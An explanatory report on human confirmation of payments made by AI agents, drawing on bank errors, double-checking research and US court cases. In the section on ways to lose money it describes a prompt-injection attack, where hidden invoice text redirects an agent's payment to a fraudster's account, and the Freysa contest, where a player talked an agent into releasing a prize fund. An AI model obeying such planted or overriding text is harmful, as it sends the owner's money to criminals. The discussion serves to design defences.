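# Human confirmation requirements for AI agents that can move money

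## How a payment is authorised, and what changes when software makes it

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions towards a goal a person has set. Some agents can now buy things in online shops, pay bills and start bank transfers. A human confirmation requirement is a rule that such a payment cannot proceed until a person approves it. The idea is much older than AI agents. Banks have long asked customers to approve payments with a code or a fingerprint, and many companies have a second employee approve the payments that one employee enters.

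A confirmation's usefulness depends on when it happens during the payment and whether anyone can reverse the payment afterwards. Both factors are easiest to see in payments that don't involve AI.

### A card purchase and a bank transfer

When a woman in Leeds buys a £60 coat from an online shop with her debit card, she types in the card number and the shop sends a payment request to its own bank. That bank forwards the request through a card network such as Visa to the woman's bank, which may ask her to prove who she is, typically with a fingerprint in its phone app. Her bank then checks her balance, runs the purchase through its fraud filters and approves or declines it, all within seconds. If it approves the purchase, it sets £60 aside, but no money moves yet. The shop claims the money later, often when it posts the coat, and the banks usually settle through the network a day or more after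 that.

Now suppose she pays a builder £2,000 by bank transfer. She opens the app with her fingerprint, types in his account details and the amount, and approves the payment. Her bank runs its checks and sends the payment through Faster Payments, the British system for instant transfers between banks. The system dates from 2008 and runs around the clock, as Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden has noted. The builder's bank normally credits him within seconds. The two banks settle with each other later, by which time he may have spent the money.

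Authentication establishes who is asking for the payment, here by fingerprint. Authorisation establishes what that person has allowed, here a single payment of £60 to this shop. Execution is the movement of the money. The word "authorisation" is ambiguous because card companies also use it for the bank's approval, which is separate from the customer's permission. When a thief succeeds in paying with a stolen card, the bank has approved a payment the customer never allowed. A human confirmation is an attempt to record the customer's own permission before execution, and it often doubles as authentication because the same fingerprint serves both purposes.

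### Why a card charge can come back and a transfer seldom does

If the coat never arrives, the woman can complain to her bank, which can recover the £60 through the card network in a process called a chargeback. This works because the shop, in order to accept cards, signed contracts that let its own bank debit it for disputed sales. The shop can contest the claim with proof of delivery, and a customer who simply regrets buying the coat has no grounds for a chargeback. In *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Munday (2026) counts these established consumer protections among the strengths of cards for agent payments.

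The builder has signed nothing of the kind. If the £2,000 went to the wrong person, the woman's bank can ask the receiving bank to return it, but whether she gets it back depends largely on whether the money is still there. A fraudster will usually have moved it. She may still get a refund, because some countries make banks compensate certain victims, but in that case a bank pays for it and the fraudster keeps the money.

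Payments in stablecoins, which are crypto tokens designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar, work more like transfers than card payments. The lawyers Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues point out in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* that the sender pushes the money out, and that the American rules protecting consumers' electronic transfers do not so far cover payments made purely in crypto. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an International Monetary Fund note (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), concludes that because a payment may be impossible to reverse once it is final, there must be ways to stop it beforehand, including human approval for high-risk or high-value payments.

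### What an agent changes

Munday recounts Visa's description of the move to agents, which has four stages. In the first, the software only recommends products. In the second, it starts a payment that the user verifies, such as a one-off bill. In the third, it pays by itself under rules set in advance, for instance renewing a service when usage passes a certain level. In the fourth, it runs chains of payments with other agents. The user confirms each payment in the second stage, but from the third stage onwards confirms only exceptions or nothing at all.

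One reason for removing the confirmation step is that the user may not be there to approve the payment. The US Payments Forum, an industry body, gives the example of an agent told to book flights when the price drops within a set period. The price may drop at four in the morning. If the agent has to wait for the user to approve the payment on her phone, the fare may be gone before she wakes up, and she loses much of the benefit of using an agent.

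The instruction may also be vague. Breeden's *Modernising money and markets* gives "book my holiday" and "refill my fridge" as examples of what a person might ask an agent to do. When the woman authorised the builder's £2,000, she specified the payee and the amount, and the bank only had to carry out the payment. "Refill my fridge" leaves the shop, the goods and the total open, so the software has to turn the request into a specific payment. Davidovic and Tourpe stress that such software can produce different outputs from identical requests. They propose confining the AI model to working out what the user wants, and having fixed rules decide whether the resulting payment may proceed. Those rules can enforce a spending cap, but they can't ensure that the agent has chosen the goods the user wanted.

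Agents can also pay quickly and in tiny amounts, for example when buying data from other software. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give the example of a service that charges a tenth of a cent per request. An agent would make a thousand payments to spend a dollar there, and nobody is going to read that many confirmations to protect so little money. Breeden has publicly doubted that a person can stand behind every action. "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents," she told a central bankers' conference in Portugal, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. Davidovic and Tourpe favour human approval for large payments, but concede that it is not enough on its own when failures come fast or in clusters.

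### Paying without fresh approval is not new

Millions of people already let money leave their accounts without approving each payment. A standing order sends a fixed sum to a fixed payee on fixed dates. A direct debit lets a payee, such as an electricity company, collect whatever the customer owes. Britain is now extending a newer arrangement, the variable recurring payment, in which a licensed firm starts a series of payments from the customer's bank account under one permission. The UK government's *Modernising payment services regulation consultation*, which closed in October 2026, proposed requiring banks to accept such permissions. These arrangements differ from an agent in who makes which decisions.

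| Arrangement | Who chooses the payee | Who sets the amount | Who sets the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing order | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Direct debit | Customer | Payee | Payee, with notice |
| Variable recurring payment | Customer | Payee or payment firm, within the customer's caps | Payee or payment firm |
| Agent with a broad instruction | Agent | Agent | Agent |

Direct debit is the useful comparison, because the customer gives up control of the amount and gets protections in return. She knows who the payee is, she gets notice of the amount, and in Britain her bank must refund her at once if the payee or the bank makes a mistake. An agent with a broad instruction makes more decisions for her, and it doesn't automatically come with an equivalent guarantee. A mandate, which is a signed digital record of what the user has allowed the agent to buy or pay, can narrow that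 instruction and make the last row of the table more like the rows above it. An agent that may pay only the electricity company, and only up to £150 a month, is similar to a direct debit with a cap.

### How far agent payments have spread

Agent payments look small in late 2026. The best count covers x402, a protocol that lets software pay for web services in stablecoins. Ling and colleagues examined every x402 payment they could identify on Base, the main blockchain for x402, over the 280 days to 23 June 2026. They found 136.7 million payments totalling $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each.

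Most of that was not commerce in any useful sense. In 21% of the payments, the money went from a wallet to itself or around a provably closed loop, and another 64% took place within clusters of linked wallets. Some clusters may be a legitimate platform's internal bookkeeping, so Ling and colleagues do not say that each has a single owner, but either way the payments are not evidence of independent buyers. Inflating the count costs little because the intermediaries that relay the payments also cover the blockchain's fees. Of the $44.1 million, at most $20.3 million could be genuine trade, and only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service the researchers could name. Among the advertised sellers that had ever received a payment, median earnings were $3.96.

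The evidence elsewhere is thinner. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), a law firm's briefing from July, reported that x402 volumes had fallen materially and that OpenAI had withdrawn its pilot. Davidovic and Tourpe described adoption in April as early and limited. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *2026 Diary of Consumer Payment Choice reveals stable consumer preferences* (2026) reports that cards still make up two-thirds of US consumer payments and that habits have barely shifted. However, payments an agent made with its owner's card would not stand out in such a survey.

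Products that let agents spend money are on the market. The American broker Robinhood, for example, lets customers' own agents spend by credit card, according to *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Mills also commissioned a survey of 5,026 British adults in April 2026. Of those who handle any personal finance task, 16% used AI for it, mostly to get information or suggestions. Asked about the future, 30% said they would use an AI that takes actions but asks permission each time, and 20% said they would use one that acts alone within goals set in advance. These figures cover AI use and stated willingness, so they are weak evidence of how many payments agents make. None of these official sources counts agent payments made by card or bank transfer, and none would reflect any growth since the summer.

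### Four ways to lose money, and what a confirmation could catch

The oldest threat is theft of credentials. A thief buys a list of stolen card numbers and uses one to order a £900 phone. If the bank sends the real cardholder a request showing the shop and the amount, she knows she is not buying a phone and refuses. Confirmation works best against this kind of fraud, provided the thief does not also control her device. Agents make it somewhat less effective, because a person whose agent shops for her gets used to requests for purchases she did not personally start, and an unfamiliar one no longer alarms her. The request would also have to show which agent made it and which of her instructions that agent was following.

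Confirmation works much less well when the fraudster has deceived the person approving the payment. Suppose a man takes a call from someone posing as his bank's fraud team and agrees to move his savings to a "safe account". When asked to confirm that he wants to send £8,000, he says yes because he intends to send it. Britain calls this an authorised push payment (APP) scam, and the *Joint response from the Financial Conduct Authority and the Payment Systems Regulator* reports 126,000 claims between October 2024 and June 2025. The victim learns nothing new from seeing the amount and account number again. He would have to see something the fraudster has hidden from him, such as a stranger's name on the receiving account, and even then the fraudster may be on the phone to explain it away.

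When an agent makes payments, a fraudster can deceive the software instead of a person through prompt injection, which means planting text in material the agent reads so that it follows an outsider's instructions. For example, an agent that pays a small firm's invoices might open one with a line of white text on a white background saying that the supplier has changed banks and giving a new account number. If the confirmation showed only the supplier's name and £3,150, the owner would approve it, because the firm does owe the supplier that amount. To catch the fraud, the owner would need to see that the account is new, whose name is on it and where the agent got the number. If the agent writes the confirmation request, the planted text can also influence the wording, so the payee and amount should come from the payment instruction itself.

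In a 2024 contest, players paid a fee per message to try to talk an AI agent called Freysa into releasing a prize fund that it had instructions never to release. One player succeeded and won about $47,000. The players wrote to the agent directly, so this was not strictly planted text, but the weakness is closely related because an outsider's message overrode the owner's instructions. A person asked to approve the transfer would presumably have refused.

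The last kind of loss can happen without a criminal. Suppose a man tells his agent to book the cheapest flight to San José next Friday. He means Costa Rica, but the agent buys a ticket to California. Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, sees the core issue in agent payments as when a payment exceeds the authority the payer gave. American law has not yet settled who pays if it does. In principle, a confirmation is well suited to catching this error, because the man knows best what he meant. But the airline is genuine and the price is plausible, so he would approve a request that listed only those details. He needs to see the destination and the date, ideally next to his own words. Munday raises a variant that is harder to spot, in which an agent retries a transaction in an unexpected way and triggers a payment nobody intended. If the agent tries to pay the same hotel twice, the second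 request looks exactly like the first, so the person can catch it only if the screen also shows the earlier payment.

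## Citibank's mistaken $900 million payment: an error that three people approved

Dual control, which banks also call maker-checker, requires one person to enter a payment and a different person to approve it. This makes theft harder, because a dishonest employee needs an accomplice, and it gives a second person the chance to notice an honest mistake. Banks also offer it to business customers, though some turn it down. Citibank used a stricter version with three people, and in August 2020 all three approved a transaction that accidentally sent out $894 million of the bank's own money.

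### What Citibank meant to do

In 2016 the cosmetics company Revlon borrowed $1.8 billion for seven years from a group of lenders. Citibank administered the loan, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. The fullest account of the mistaken payment is in the federal appeals court ruling *Citibank, N.A. v. Brigade Capital Management, LP* (2d Cir. 2022), which takes its facts largely from the trial judge's findings.

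On 11 August 2020, a few of the lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a share of a newer one. Revlon decided to pay all the lenders the $7.8 million in interest that had built up so far. It did not intend to repay the outstanding principal of about $894 million, which was not due for another three years.

In Flexcube, Citibank's loan software, the easiest and perhaps only way to pay the interest was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were paying off the entire loan. The employee then had to divert the principal to a "wash account", which kept the money inside the bank. Flexcube sent payments out by wire by default. To override this, the employee had to tick three boxes, labelled PRINCIPAL, FRONT and FUND, and enter the wash account's number for each.

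### Three approvals and one shared misunderstanding

Citibank called its procedure "six-eye" approval. A maker entered the payment, a checker reviewed it, and an approver, a senior manager in Delaware, gave final approval. The maker and the checker worked for Wipro, a contractor based in India.

All three men believed, contrary to the instruction manual, that setting the PRINCIPAL field was enough. *Citibank's $900 Million Black Swan*, a commentary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, reproduces the screen, which makes their mistake easy to understand because the principal does appear to be going to an internal ledger account. The maker set only the PRINCIPAL field and emailed the checker. The checker reviewed the entry, saw what he expected, and emailed the approver that the principal was set to go to the wash account. The approver replied, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going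 to wash."

As the checker released the payment, one more safeguard appeared, a warning that funds would leave the bank, and he had to confirm that he wanted to continue. The warning didn't show the amount or whether the funds were the interest, the principal or both. He expected $7.8 million of interest to leave the bank, so he clicked "YES".

Showing the amount alone might not have been enough. The maker later saved screenshots that listed both $7.8 million and $894 million as paid, but he saw nothing wrong because he thought the larger sum had gone to the wash account. The warning needed to state both the amount and the destination, for example that about $902 million would leave the bank.

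The checker discovered the error at about nine the next morning during routine reconciliation, when he compared the payments the bank expected to make with those it had actually made and found enormous gaps. He could now see that the money had gone, which he had not realized the day before because he misunderstood a settings screen. Even so, the team at first blamed the software, and the approver warned colleagues that the wash account function was broken.

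### Who kept the money

Citibank asked for the principal back that afternoon. Managers acting for about 200 lenders returned about $385 million. Ten other investment managers, whose clients had received about $500 million, refused. Revlon's loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar because of the company's poor finances, so returning the money meant exchanging full repayment for a claim worth less than a third as much.

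In February 2021 the trial judge, Jesse Furman, ruled that the lenders could keep the money. New York law normally requires people to return money paid to them by mistake. But an exception called discharge for value lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment of money it is owed, provided it did not cause the mistake by misrepresentation and had no notice of it. Revlon owed the lenders exactly what they had received, and Furman found that they had no notice of the error.

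The Second Circuit overturned that judgment in September 2022. It held that the exception did not apply because the loan was not yet due and because the managers had notice of the mistake. Citibank's statements to the lenders on the day of the payment had mentioned only interest. An employee at Allstate, one of the ten managers, had asked colleagues, "Could this be a mistake?", although she testified that she meant the report of the payment, not the payment itself. None of the ten asked Citibank or Revlon whether the payment was a mistake.

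Revlon had filed for bankruptcy three months before the appeal ruling. Citibank settled with all ten managers in December 2022, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*. By then, the bank had gone more than two years without the disputed $500 million. It had recovered the other $385 million quickly only because the recipients agreed to send it back.

### The $81 trillion credit

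Citi made a much larger error in April 2024 but lost no money. It credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, according to a Financial Times report recounted in *Citi's $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes* (Estrada, 2025). The employee handling the payment and a second official assigned to check it both missed the mistake. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the credit went through, and Citi reversed the credit several hours later.

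Reuters' *Citigroup mistakenly credits customer account with $81 trillion* (2025) notes that no money left the bank. Citi told Estrada that the error was between two of its own ledger accounts, that a payment of that size could never have gone out, and that other controls would have stopped any funds from leaving. It did not confirm the amount. The Financial Times also counted ten "near misses" of $1 billion or more at Citi in a year, in which the bank credited the wrong amount but was able to recover it.

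The Revlon error was hard to see on the screen. Anyone who read the figure should have noticed an $81 trillion credit, so the second official probably approved it without really reading it. The employee who caught it was looking at the resulting balances, much as the Revlon checker was during his reconciliation. In both cases, the approvers missed the error, and it was found by checking what had actually happened to the accounts. Such a check happens only after the payment. In 2024 that was soon enough because the money was still inside Citi, but in 2020 it was too late.

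### Why a second checker has to be independent

Suppose each of two checkers misses a bad payment with probability m. If their misses are independent, so that one person's miss makes the other's no more likely, both will miss the payment with probability m². With m = 0.2, a single checker lets through 200 of every 1,000 bad payments, and two independent checkers let through 40.

In practice, people who work together tend to miss the same things. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when the two people always miss the same payments. For two checkers with the same miss rate, ρ is the probability that both miss, minus m², divided by m(1−m). Rearranging that definition gives

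probability that both miss = m² + ρm(1−m).

With m = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12%. That is three times the 4% for independent checkers, and worse than one careful person who misses 10%.

| Correlation (ρ), with m = 0.2 | Bad payments that both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
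| 1 | 20% | 0% |

For the Revlon payment, the correlation between the three approvers' errors was effectively 1, because all three men held the same false belief about the software. A fourth colleague with that belief would have approved the payment too.

Two checkers' misses can be correlated even if the checkers never speak to each other, because some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose half of all bad payments are so obvious that nobody misses them, and each checker independently misses 40% of the rest. Each then misses 20% overall, as before. But both miss 16% of the difficult half, which is 8% of all bad payments and double the 4% given by m².

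A second checker can also make the first one less careful. If each relaxes because the other is there, and m rises from 0.2 to 0.3 with ρ still at 0.5, the pair will miss 19.5% of bad payments, about the same as the 20% that one attentive checker would miss alone.

### What hospitals have learned about double-checking

Few controlled studies have examined second approvers in banks. Hospitals offer better evidence, because many require two nurses to check certain medicines and researchers can compare the dose a nurse gives with the patient's records. Researchers distinguish an independent check, in which the second nurse verifies the drug and dose herself, from a primed check, in which the first nurse says something that may influence her answer, such as "This is ten milligrams of morphine, isn't it?"

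*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020) draws on observations of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of those doses. Nurses nearly always did one, but only 36 of the checks, or 1%, were independent. For these doses, double-checking had no significant association with errors. The estimated odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 21% higher. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average.

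That result applies mostly to primed checks, since 36 independent checks are too few to judge. Westbrook and colleagues also found that when nurses double-checked by choice, the odds of an error were 29% lower. The nurses may have paid more attention to checks they chose to do, or those who volunteered may already have been more careful. An observational study can't separate these two explanations.

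Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that two checkers do better than one. Of the three good-quality studies, one found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association and the third reported only how often staff followed the rule. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a patient-safety organisation, disagreed in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, arguing that hospitals should keep using independent checks judiciously.

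Evidence from experiments is more favorable to double-checking. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that double-checking increased error detection among nurses in a simulated case. A literature summary by NursingCenter (2019) suggests that the benefit depends on the type of error. Double checks were better at catching a wrong vial, but their advantage on weight-based doses was not statistically significant. *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events*, from 2 Minute Medicine, describes a trial in which pairs of emergency doctors who systematically cross-checked each other had fewer adverse events, mainly because of fewer near misses.

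The most useful result for payments may be a 2010 simulation by White and colleagues, which ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* includes in a table of detection rates. Nurses double-checking a colleague's work used a checklist to look for medicines meant for a different patient. They caught 15% of these errors with an ordinary checklist and 80% with one that specifically prompted them to verify the patient's identity.

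Working conditions probably explain some of the gap between simulations and real wards. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies, found that nurses skipped checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a free colleague, or a feeling that the risk was low. It also notes that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, one nurse saw no need to repeat the full check on a familiar dose because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". An approver who sees payments to the same supplier every month could easily think the same way. Zhao and colleagues recommend keeping the double-check requirement for higher-risk situations.

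### Does dual control reduce fraud?

Companies usually turn to figures from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) here. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* analyses 2,402 cases in which people defrauded their own employers. Dual control is not one of the 18 controls it examines. The closest is management review, which covers much more than approving payments. Organisations with management review lost a median of $84,000 per case, against $186,000 for those without it, and uncovered the fraud after 10 months instead of 18.

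There are good reasons not to read these correlations as the effect of the control. ACFE asked each fraud examiner about the largest case they had recently investigated, so the data exclude organisations where a control prevented fraud altogether or where fraud is still undiscovered. Organisations with management review also differ from those without it in other ways, including size. Management review was in place at 79% of organisations with at least 100 employees, compared with 41% of smaller ones. All 18 controls were also associated with lower losses. Organisations with a code of conduct lost half as much as those without one, and those with employee support programmes lost 36% less. A code of conduct is unlikely to halve theft by itself. More likely, well-run organisations have codes of conduct and also catch thieves sooner.

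In the same data, examiners named the override of an existing control as the main weakness in 19% of cases. The median loss was $55,000 when one person acted alone and $224,000 when two or more worked together. Groups may attempt bigger frauds, but collusion also defeats dual control, because a second approval gives no protection when the maker and the checker have agreed to steal.

### Checking an agent's work

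A person who approves a payment from an agent's summary is in much the same position as Citibank's approver, who received a reassuring note from the man whose work he was supposed to check. If text hidden in the £3,150 invoice has fooled a small firm's agent, the owner can read the summary carefully and still approve the fraud, because the summary is based on the agent's mistake.

She would be more likely to catch a misunderstanding of her own request, such as a ticket to the wrong San José, because she already knows what she meant. For the invoice, she needs a second source of information, such as the account number the firm used last time, drawn from its bank records and shown beside the new one. The checklist experiment suggests also asking her a specific question: "This account is different from the one you paid in March. Have you checked the change with the supplier?" Such a question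 should appear only when something has changed, because people stop reading requests that are nearly always harmless.

A second AI model costs less than a human approver, and its performance doesn't decline with repetition, but hidden text in an invoice that fools one copy of a model will probably fool another copy. A model from a different developer may have different weaknesses, though it would still read the fraudster's text. Before relying on a second model, a firm can measure how often both models miss the same bad invoices. Suppose it tests them on 1,000 bad invoices and each misses 50, including 30 that both miss. The correlation between their errors is then (0.03 − 0.05²) ÷ (0.05 × 0.95), or about 0.58. If their errors were independent, both models would miss only two or three of the same invoices on average.

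The firm could also keep the invoice away from the second model and give it only the payment instruction, the supplier's past payments and the owner's original request. The hidden text could not then directly influence that model, but the model could not tell whether the invoice supports the amount. For a changed bank account, the firm may not need a model, because a fixed rule can hold every payment to an account the firm has never paid before. Wording on an invoice cannot override the rule, but the rule will also hold payments to suppliers who really have changed banks, and someone will have to check those by hand.

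## Patco and Choice Escrow: two court cases on how banks confirmed business payments

When a thief logs in to a company's online bank account and sends its money away, either the bank or the company must bear the loss. Two American appeals courts ruled on such thefts in 2012 and 2014, and both examined how the bank had asked its customer to confirm payments. Patco Construction's bank had begun asking security questions on nearly every payment, and the court found the bank's security inadequate. In the other case, Choice Escrow had to bear the loss after turning down dual control.

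### The rule behind both cases

Both cases fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that American states have enacted to govern business transfers. A separate federal law governs consumer transfers.

If a thief sends a payment order in a company's name, Article 4A normally makes the bank refund the money with interest. The bank can avoid this by showing that the company authorised the order after all, but that seldom works with a stolen log-in, because the bank has seen only a message on a screen. More often it relies on a security procedure, which is a method it has agreed with the customer for verifying that orders are genuine. Under the Maine Legislature's *Authorized and verified payment orders*, the thief's order binds the customer if two things are true:

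- The security procedure was "commercially reasonable".
- The bank accepted the order in good faith and followed both the procedure and the customer's written instructions.

Even then, the customer can shift the loss back to the bank by proving that the thief did not get access or information from any person or thing the customer controlled. This is hard to prove when an office computer had a virus.

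A judge decides whether a procedure was commercially reasonable by considering the customer's wishes, the size, type and frequency of its usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use. The procedure need not be the best available. A weaker procedure also counts as reasonable if the customer chose it after turning down a reasonable one and agreed in writing to be bound by it.

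### Patco: the same questions for every payment

Patco, a small property developer in Sanford, Maine, used online banking mainly for its weekly payroll. It made these payments on Fridays, always from its office computers, and the largest was $36,634.74. These facts come from the First Circuit's opinion in *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (2012).

Patco's bank, Ocean Bank, had installed a fairly sophisticated security package by January 2007. The software gave each payment a risk score from 0 to 1,000 based on factors such as the computer, the location and the amount. Patco's scores usually ran from 10 to 214. A score above 750 triggered "challenge questions", which were personal questions the user had answered in advance. The bank could also set a dollar amount above which the questions appeared whatever the score. It set this at $100,000 in August 2007 and lowered it to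 $1 in June 2008, a change it later defended as a way to target low-value fraud. From then on, Patco's staff had to answer the questions every time they made a payment.

In May 2009, someone who had an employee's ID, password and answers to the security questions sent six payments from Patco's account to many people Patco had never paid. The table shows which payments would have triggered the questions under the old $100,000 threshold.

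| Date in May 2009 | Amount | Risk score | Questions under the old threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $56,594 | 790 | Yes, because of the score |
| 8 | $115,620 | Not given | Yes, because of the amount |
| 11 | $99,068 | 720 | No |
| 12 | $91,959 | 563 | No |
| 13 | $113,647 | 785 | Yes, for both reasons |
| 14 | $111,963 | Not given | Yes, because of the amount |

Nobody at the bank looked at the scores. Patco discovered the theft only because the thief had entered some invalid account numbers, so the bank mailed return notices to the home of one of Patco's principals. He received the first on the evening of 13 May, and Patco called the bank the next morning. The thief sent the sixth payment that morning, and the bank processed it anyway, then blocked part of it. In all, the thief sent $588,851. The bank blocked or recovered $243,407, leaving Patco with a loss of $345,444.

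A trial judge ruled for the bank, but the First Circuit reversed that decision in July 2012. It reasoned that asking the questions on every payment gave criminals far more chances to capture the answers with a keylogger, a program that records what a user types. The company behind the risk-scoring software had advised banks in 2005 to ask such questions only when something looked unusual. The $1 threshold also made the risk score pointless, because a payment that scored 790 triggered the same questions as the weekly payroll.

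The bank knew that keylogger fraud was increasing, but it did not review high-scoring payments or phone customers about them. Many other New England banks used password-generating tokens or checked suspicious payments by hand. The court blamed "these collective failures taken as a whole, rather than any single failure", so it did not hold that a $1 threshold is unreasonable in itself.

It also never established how the thief got the answers. A consultant found traces of Zeus malware on Patco's computers, but the scan deleted the key needed to work out what the malware could have captured. The First Circuit sent the case back to the trial court and suggested that the parties consider settling. They settled that November. The bank repaid the $345,000 plus about $45,000 in interest, according to *Bank Agrees to Reimburse Hacking Victim $300K in Precedent-Setting Case* (Zetter, 2012).

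### Choice Escrow: the check the customer refused

Choice Escrow, a Missouri company, held home buyers' money until their purchases closed and then wired it to the sellers. The Eighth Circuit's *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014) describes four security measures that Choice's bank offered. Choice used two of them, passwords and software that recognised each employee's computer. It declined the other two, a daily limit on wires and dual control, and signed a waiver acknowledging the risk of going without dual control.

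In November 2009, one of Choice's underwriters warned the company about criminals who used viruses to steal passwords and wire money abroad. Jim Payne, a director at Choice, forwarded the warning to the bank and asked whether it could limit foreign wires. The bank replied that it couldn't stop only foreign wires, and recommended dual control again. Payne refused because a colleague was often alone in the office, so dual control would be "really tough unless we all shared pass words."

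A Choice employee later fell for such an attack. The virus gave a thief her password and let him imitate her computer, so the bank's software recognised his computer as hers. On 17 March 2010 he wired $440,000 to Cyprus, and attempts to recover it failed. The bank routinely faxed Choice a confirmation of each wire, but only after sending the money.

The Eighth Circuit accepted that passwords and computer recognition might no longer have been adequate by 2010, but the bank won because it had also offered dual control, which requires one employee to enter a payment and another to approve it. Choice argued that dual control did not suit its staffing. The judges rejected this because the employee who was often alone was not authorised to send wires. The two authorised employees worked full time, so one could enter a payment in the morning and the other could approve it in the afternoon. Choice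 could also have authorised more people.

Choice also argued that someone at the bank should have reviewed the payment. The wire carried the note "invoice:equipment", which was odd for a company that handled house purchases. But the amount was not unusual compared with Choice's past wires, and the bank had about 400,000 checking customers. Its staff only routed payments that had already passed the automated checks, and Choice knew this. The court therefore found that the bank acted in good faith. It contrasted the case with one in which a bank allowed $5 million of overdrafts on an account that usually held nothing.

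The refusal may have cost Choice more than the $440,000, because the Eighth Circuit also let the bank seek legal fees from the company under their contract.

The judges were too optimistic in concluding that two employees of the same company were unlikely to fall for the same scam. They based this on the observation that perhaps one in every few thousand people who receive a malicious email clicks on it. But colleagues in a small office may get the same convincing email, and a virus may spread between their computers, so their failures can be correlated, as those of Citibank's approvers were. The judges argued more convincingly that, with dual control, the thief's wire would have sat in a queue where the second employee could see a payment that nobody at Choice had entered.

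### What regulators now expect

Both courts relied on guidance that the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), a joint body of American bank regulators, issued in 2005. It distinguishes something a user knows, such as a password, from something she has, such as a bank card, and something she is, such as a fingerprint. The regulators considered any one of these inadequate on its own for high-risk transactions, including payments to other people.

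At both banks, using an unfamiliar computer only prompted more questions. The thief who stole from Patco therefore needed only the right information, even though the bank had bought the package as multi-factor security. The thief who stole from Choice got past the second factor by imitating Choice's computer.

The FFIEC added a supplement to its 2005 guidance in 2011 and replaced both documents in 2021, according to a bulletin from the OCC (2021), which regulates national banks. The 2005 guidance dealt only with how customers log in, according to the law firm Cozen O'Connor. The FDIC, which insures bank deposits, summarizes the 2021 guidance as also covering employees, third parties and service accounts, and as describing how banks can use multi-factor authentication "or controls of equivalent strength". Service accounts are log-ins for software rather than people, so the guidance on them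 is the part closest to an agent's access. The NCUA's *FFIEC Issues Guidance on Authentication and Access to Financial Institution Services* (2021) adds that the guidance mentions the risks of payments that customers themselves send.

The 2021 guidance offers examples of good practice and endorses no particular framework, according to Sidley's summary, *FFIEC Guidance on Authentication and Access to Financial Institution Services and Systems*. Banks can't treat it as a checklist that settles the legal question, because a court would still have to ask what was reasonable for the particular customer.

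### When asking more often weakens a check

A little arithmetic shows why the $1 threshold was dangerous. Suppose a keylogger stays on a computer while the user makes n payments, and each payment has an independent probability q of triggering the questions. The chance that the keylogger records the answers is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If the challenge questions appear on 1% of payments, a keylogger present for eight weekly payrolls has a 7.7% chance of recording the answers. If they appear on every payment, it can record them during the first payroll. Under the old threshold, Patco's ordinary payroll would not have triggered the questions, because its amounts and scores were well below the levels that did. A thief who had only the password would probably have been stopped by the questions on 7 May, when his first payment scored 790.

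The lower threshold triggered questions about two of the stolen payments, together worth $191,027, that would not have triggered any under the old rule. This could have helped if the thief had not known the answers. The bank's mistake was to ask more often for a secret that anyone could reuse after seeing it once. A token that generates a new password each time is less vulnerable to this. The First Circuit noted that a thief would have to use a captured code within seconds and could not reuse it for the next payment.

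Most approvals of an agent's payments are more like the token. If a business owner approves a payment with a fingerprint on her phone, a thief learns nothing he can use later. But if she types a password or PIN into the computer the agent is using, malware, or an agent acting on planted instructions, might capture it.

The other half of the court's criticism applies to agents more widely. An owner who gets identical requests for a $12 subscription and a $9,000 payment to a new account can't benefit from any information the software has about how they differ. This is a good reason for a firm to stop approving its agent's routine payments one by one. But Ocean Bank's software correctly flagged the thefts and the bank did nothing about them, so a firm that removes routine approvals still needs a rule that holds unusual payments until somebody has looked at them.

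### When refusing a check moves the loss

Suppose a firm's bank offers to hold every payment by the firm's AI agent until an employee approves it. The firm finds this slow, signs a waiver and lets the agent pay without approval. If a thief then steals the agent's log-in and empties the account, the firm is in almost the same position as Choice. It will probably bear the loss, provided that the bank's offer was reasonable and the bank followed the remaining security procedure.

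Under that proviso, a bank can't shift losses to a customer by offering a check that the customer has no practical way to use. A firm whose agent makes 1,000 ten-cent payments a day could fairly object if the bank's only alternative was to approve each one, but its objection would be much weaker if it had to approve only payments that exceeded $500 or went to new payees. Choice's objection failed because the judges could see how its two authorised employees might have shared the work.

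The legal position is different if the approval step is a setting in the agent's own software and the firm switches it off. Under Article 4A, a security procedure is one the bank and the customer have agreed on, so a setting the bank doesn't know about would not normally count. The firm also hasn't signed a waiver with the bank.

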